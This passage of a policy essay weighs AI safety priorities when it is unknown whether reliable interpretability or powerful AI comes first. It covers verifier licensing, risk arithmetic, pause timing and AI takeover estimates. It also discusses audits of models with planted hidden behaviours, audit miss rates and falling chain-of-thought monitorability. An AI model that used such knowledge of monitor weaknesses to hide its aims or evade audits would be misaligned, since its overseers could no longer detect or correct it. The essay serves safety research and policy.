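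However, real-world results reveal a bad verifier only slowly. Suppose a careless verifier approves ten models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. After three years, there is a 74% chance that no disaster has occurred. For a careful verifier whose models each carry a 0.1% risk, the chance is 97%. The two would usually have identical records, and companies would have a strong incentive to hire the faster and cheaper one. The July FRONTIER text bars financial ties between a company and the firm that audits its compliance, but the company may still pay for the audit.

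Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, and would have to find every part of an applicant's plan adequate before granting a licence. That official would need to know whether a proposed scan works, which the law was supposed to leave to the verifiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill gives the office no money and no power to demand documents.

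The same difficulty affects tests that the government runs itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass an assessment would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, because the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But the paper argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five leading companies. That seems right for the next few years. One well-paid team that examined every leading model would also gain experience that several competing verifiers would have to acquire separately.

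Liability lets each company choose how to prevent harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company that expected interpretability to prevent such harm would have a reason to use it. A court would judge the results after the damage was done. Liability could work for a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, but a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay.

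Regulators could test verifiers before licensing them, which would reduce the need to choose between mandating a particular technique and trusting a verifier's judgment. They could give each verifier a mix of ordinary models and models with secretly planted flaws, then publish how many flaws it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Verifiers could use any method, and the test would expose a careless one within weeks. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score should earn a verifier its licence but not be treated as proof that the models it approves are safe.

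## How to set priorities when the order is unknown

Governments and companies have to choose what to fund and require before anyone knows whether interpretability or powerful AI will come first. They can still compare how much each measure would help in either case.

### Three possible worlds

If "reliable" interpretability means near-certain detection of dangerous hidden aims, there are three possibilities to plan for: it comes before powerful AI, powerful AI comes first while the tools still miss many flaws, or reliable interpretability never comes. Wiblin reports in the introduction to his interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead", so the third possibility should be taken seriously.

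A commenter on Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggested rating AI safety measures separately for early and late arrival dates, because a measure that rates well for every date is a good choice for someone who is very unsure. The table below rates measures separately for each order of arrival. Each rating is a rough judgement of how much the measure would reduce risk if the world were heading for that order without it.

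| Measures | Reliable interpretability comes first | Powerful AI comes first, with partial tools | Reliable interpretability never comes | Worth having in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research | Low, since the tools would be ready anyway | High if the gap is short, otherwise moderate | Low to moderate, from better partial tools | Only if partial tools are useful |
| More time | Low | High if researchers use it well | Depends on whether other safety research makes progress | No |
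| Disclosure and testing | High | High | Moderate | Yes |
| Other safeguards, such as containment and monitoring | Moderate | High | Very high | Yes |

Disclosure and testing rate well even when interpretability comes first, because a scan protects nobody if the company skips it or ignores the result. If reliable tools never come, blind tests would at least show how little a clean result means, which might stop companies from dropping other precautions.

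*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, and their colleagues, also recommends policies that have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. These include public reporting of how companies manage automated research, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal testers at CAISI, and better technology for verifying what data centres are doing. Barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology, by some optimistic counts. The paper's standard is stricter than the table's because it includes a policy's downsides. A containment rule that kept useful models off the market would fail this standard, even if the rule reduced risk in all three worlds.

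### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if powerful AI comes first and 4% if reliable interpretability does. If *p* is the chance that interpretability comes first, the overall risk, in per cent, is

4*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 6*p*

A research programme that raises *p* by 10 percentage points cuts the risk by 0.6 points, whatever the starting value of *p*. A safeguard that lowers the 10% to 9% helps only if powerful AI comes first, so it cuts the risk by 1 − *p* points.

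| Chance that interpretability comes first | Overall risk | Cut from the research programme | Cut from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 7.6% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 70% | 5.8% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

If the two cost the same, the safeguard is the better use of money when *p* is below 40%. So the later people expect interpretability to arrive, the more they should spend on other safeguards. Being far behind is a reason to hurry only if hurrying would change the order or improve the tools people have in the meantime.

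The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions:

- If companies often ignored bad scans, an early solution might lower the risk only to 8%. The research programme would then cut the risk by 0.2 points, and the safeguard would be better unless *p* were above 80%.
- If the research also improved partial tools, so that the risk when powerful AI comes first fell from 10% to 9.5%, the programme would cut the overall risk by a full point at a *p* of 10%. It would then beat the safeguard.
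- If the safeguard also lowered the 4% to 3.6%, it would cut the risk by 0.58 points at a *p* of 70%, almost as much as the research programme.
- If there were a 40% chance that reliable interpretability is impossible, and the programme could raise *p* by 10 points only if it is possible, the expected cut would fall from 0.6 to 0.36 points.

Research may also have no effect when time is very short. Suppose powerful AI has an even chance of arriving within a year, too soon for new research to change the order. If it arrives later, interpretability has a 70% chance of coming first, and the research programme raises that to 80%. The programme now cuts the overall risk by only 0.3 points. A safeguard that is ready within the year cuts it by 0.65 points, mostly because it helps if powerful AI arrives early. But if the safeguard also takes more than a year to build, it cuts the risk by only 0.15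 points, and research is the better choice. How soon a measure starts working can therefore matter more than whether it is research or a safeguard.

### When extra time reduces the risk

Delay needs a separate calculation because it can increase the risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes that AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually everything. It also supposes that going at this speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a government limit on each company's risk could reduce the takeover risk to around 40%.

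Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around these guesses. The monthly risk is

(risk from running the current model + risk from advancing to a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, including interpretability. The two risks in the brackets are Bostrom's state risk and step risk, and more knowledge reduces both. To match the 40% figure, Gan assumes that a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later risk.

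If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing down would raise the risk of catastrophe. Requiring companies to use most of their computing power for customers and safety research would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. Making companies use old models for their AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

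A 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if research achieved nothing, because the company would keep acquiring chips during the pause and later get through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that advancing twice as fast is only twice as risky per month. If it were much riskier than that, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

Delay looks much better if safety research works. Gan considers a company that spends a year entirely on safety research, then develops AI at the original pace and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Even if research were only 69% as productive as he assumes, the risk would be 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The slowdown requirement raised the risk by 5.4 points when research was useless, but lowered it by 15 to 71 points in ten versions of the model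 with different assumptions about safety research. So that kind of slowdown is harmful only if research is much less productive than Gan assumes.

The best time for a pause depends on how well knowledge carries over to stronger models. Gan finds that a year-long pause should start at once if all of it carries over. If half of it is lost by the end, and research on the strongest models is three times as productive, the best start is about nine months in. This resembles the disagreement between Amodei and Bostrom over when to use up a lead. Interpretability researchers could help settle it by testing how many of their findings about one model hold for the next.

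Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but governments can still make some decisions without that number. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares fixed ways of dividing a company's computing power among customers, capabilities and safety, under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research does not also advance capabilities, a regulator who had to choose without knowing which assumption was true faced a risk at most 0.28 points higher than a fully informed one. In the other three, not knowing could raise the risk by several points. Gan does not separate interpretability from other safety research, but for dividing up chips, finding out whether interpretability research makes models stronger may be more useful than finding out exactly how productive it is.

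### Which arrival date to prepare for

People also have to decide whether to prepare for AI that arrives soon or late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that preparing for an early arrival can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Later arrival leaves time for many other people to work on the problem, so one extra person makes less difference. In his model, the value of extra work aimed at a particular period is proportional to

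chance of AI arriving then × relevance of today's work ÷ total work done by then

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon (within 20 years) as later (in the following 50), that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, and that ten times as much work would be done if AI came later. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI.

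The result changes if today's work attracts more people to the field. Cotton-Barratt calculated that work aimed at later AI would then be about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. But his estimates are 11 years old, and most forecasters now expect AI much sooner. If early and late arrival were equally likely and his other numbers still held, work aimed at early AI would be 15 times as valuable in the first calculation, and three times as valuable in the one that includes attracting more people.

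Cotton-Barratt's formula is less convincing when the deadline is very close. It treats the first hour of work as the most valuable, but a scan that needs six years of research may be useless after one year. The formula suits work that helps a little at every stage, such as improving partial tools or building test sets.

Some work is useful only if people start early. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) lists several reasons to start early, including growth and "serial depth", the need to do some work in a fixed sequence. Training researchers is an example of growth, and complete reverse engineering probably has a lot of serial depth. But auditing a particular model has to wait until the model exists.

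Priorities also depend on who is preparing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. Skilled people who can start immediately should give more weight to the early end of that range, because few others can help in time. Funders should give more weight to the later end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. An interpretability researcher at a leading company might therefore concentrate on tools for the next few models, while a foundation funds PhDs.

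Forethought also points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards is likely to go well. In its two rough estimates, that future is about 30% and 50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought says that redoing the exercise on another day could easily change the answer, so these numbers are more useful for showing what to consider than for choosing a date.

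### Four recommendations and the beliefs behind them

People who recommend research first usually believe that interpretability is a few years behind and that more effort can close the gap. This was Amodei's main message in 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists based its memo on it. But the Federation also says that a strong safety strategy needs evaluations and control measures. Current forecasts make it harder to defend recommending research alone, because near-certain detection looks unlikely to arrive before AI that beats experts at nearly everything. The best argument for the recommendation is that more research would also produce better partial tools.

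By September 2026, Amodei was prioritizing delay because he believed that safety work could no longer keep up. He also wanted the public to have time to debate how society should use the technology, which is some reason for delay even if reliable interpretability tools never come. A slowdown and faster research also complement each other, because researchers can do more with an extra year if they already have good tools and enough chips.

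Nanda's recommendation, a portfolio of imperfect checks that fail in different ways, depends least on the order, because he doubts that any one check will be reliable enough for superintelligence. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues show why variety helps. They gave an AI auditor either ordinary chat access alone or chat access plus the results of Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations. These are the results for two of the behaviours they had planted:

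| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's results as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

On average, the two set-ups found the behaviour 60% and 61% of the time. If runs were independent, one audit of each kind would find it about 85% of the time, compared with 73% for two audits with chat alone. Real runs on the same model are probably not independent, and these behaviours show the contrast between the set-ups unusually clearly.

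The most cautious recommendation is to build no superintelligence until people understand it. Its supporters believe that powerful AI will arrive many years before interpretability is solved and that partial interpretability tools won't be good enough. The AI Futures Project comes close to this position in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Semafor reports that the project wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said that people need to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

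A delay until 2040 is different from a delay until people understand the system, because interpretability might be ready in 2032 or still unreliable in 2040. If reliable interpretability is impossible, requiring it would amount to a permanent ban unless governments accepted other evidence of safety. Supporters of this requirement should say what miss rate would satisfy them and what other evidence they would accept.

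### Signs that should change the priorities

Nobody knows whether interpretability will be solved before or after powerful AI, so decision-makers should watch for evidence and agree in advance how they will respond to it. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Sign | Recent evidence | What should change the plan | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in blind audits | The best tool tested on AuditBench missed 42% of planted behaviours | Below 10% in repeated audits of current models | Give scans more weight in release decisions |
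| Delay before tools work on new models | AuditBench's main models were built on one that was 14 months old | Delay grows longer than the time between major releases | Put more into containment and slower releases |
| Monitorability on hard tasks | GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessor | Another large fall | Rely less on the chain of thought and more on white-box methods and containment |
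| Pace of AI research | Anthropic's progress was about twice its earlier rate | A further large increase | Favour measures that can work within months |
| Results of safety research | Nobody has measured its effect on catastrophic risk | A year of extra work barely lowers miss rates | Stop counting on short delays |

Miss rates need careful reading because they can depend on how researchers built the test model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. That training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their written reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method. The logit lens, a simple white-box tool, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

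The pattern was similar in another set of 19 models, where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, just as an obvious trace of the training can make it look better. A fall in the miss rate means little unless auditors use comparable test models each time. The correlations come from small models, so the effect might be different in large ones.

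The 14-month delay is also a rough measure. Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench in February 2026 and built its main models on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. They may have chosen it because anyone can download it. Anthropic has examined newer models with its own interpretability tools, but using a tool on a new model doesn't establish how often it fails there. The most useful number would be the time between a model's release and the first blind audit of how often the tools fail on it. If companies release major models every ten weeks, a 14-month delay leaves auditors about six models behind.

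To track changes in monitorability, testers should keep the monitor and the tasks the same. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests each model before and after training with the same three monitors and 12 tasks. Testers should also include hard tasks, because an average over easy tasks could hide a decline where monitoring matters most. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks and could fall as a model's capabilities improved.

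A warning is more valuable if people have kept resources to respond with. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) modelled funders who learn, shortly beforehand, exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funders could spend 10% of their money in the last six months, their chance of success was 36% higher in relative terms than without the warning. If they could spend 20% over the last year, it was 56% higher. Real signs will be much less clear, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

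Funders can also hold back too much money. Using their best-guess assumptions, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend about 35% of their capital each year if AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is hard, and under 10% if AGI is likely only by 2050. Giving up on the case where AGI arrives early to save for a later one was rarely the best plan, and made sense mainly when success in the early case was very unlikely and a few more decades of preparation would make a large difference.

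Chips and staff can also serve as a reserve. The Institute for Progress proposes defining in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the AI it already has. Governments could make similar plans based on miss rates and monitorability. They should set the thresholds before seeing the results, because a company about to release a profitable model has a strong incentive to accept a bad result.
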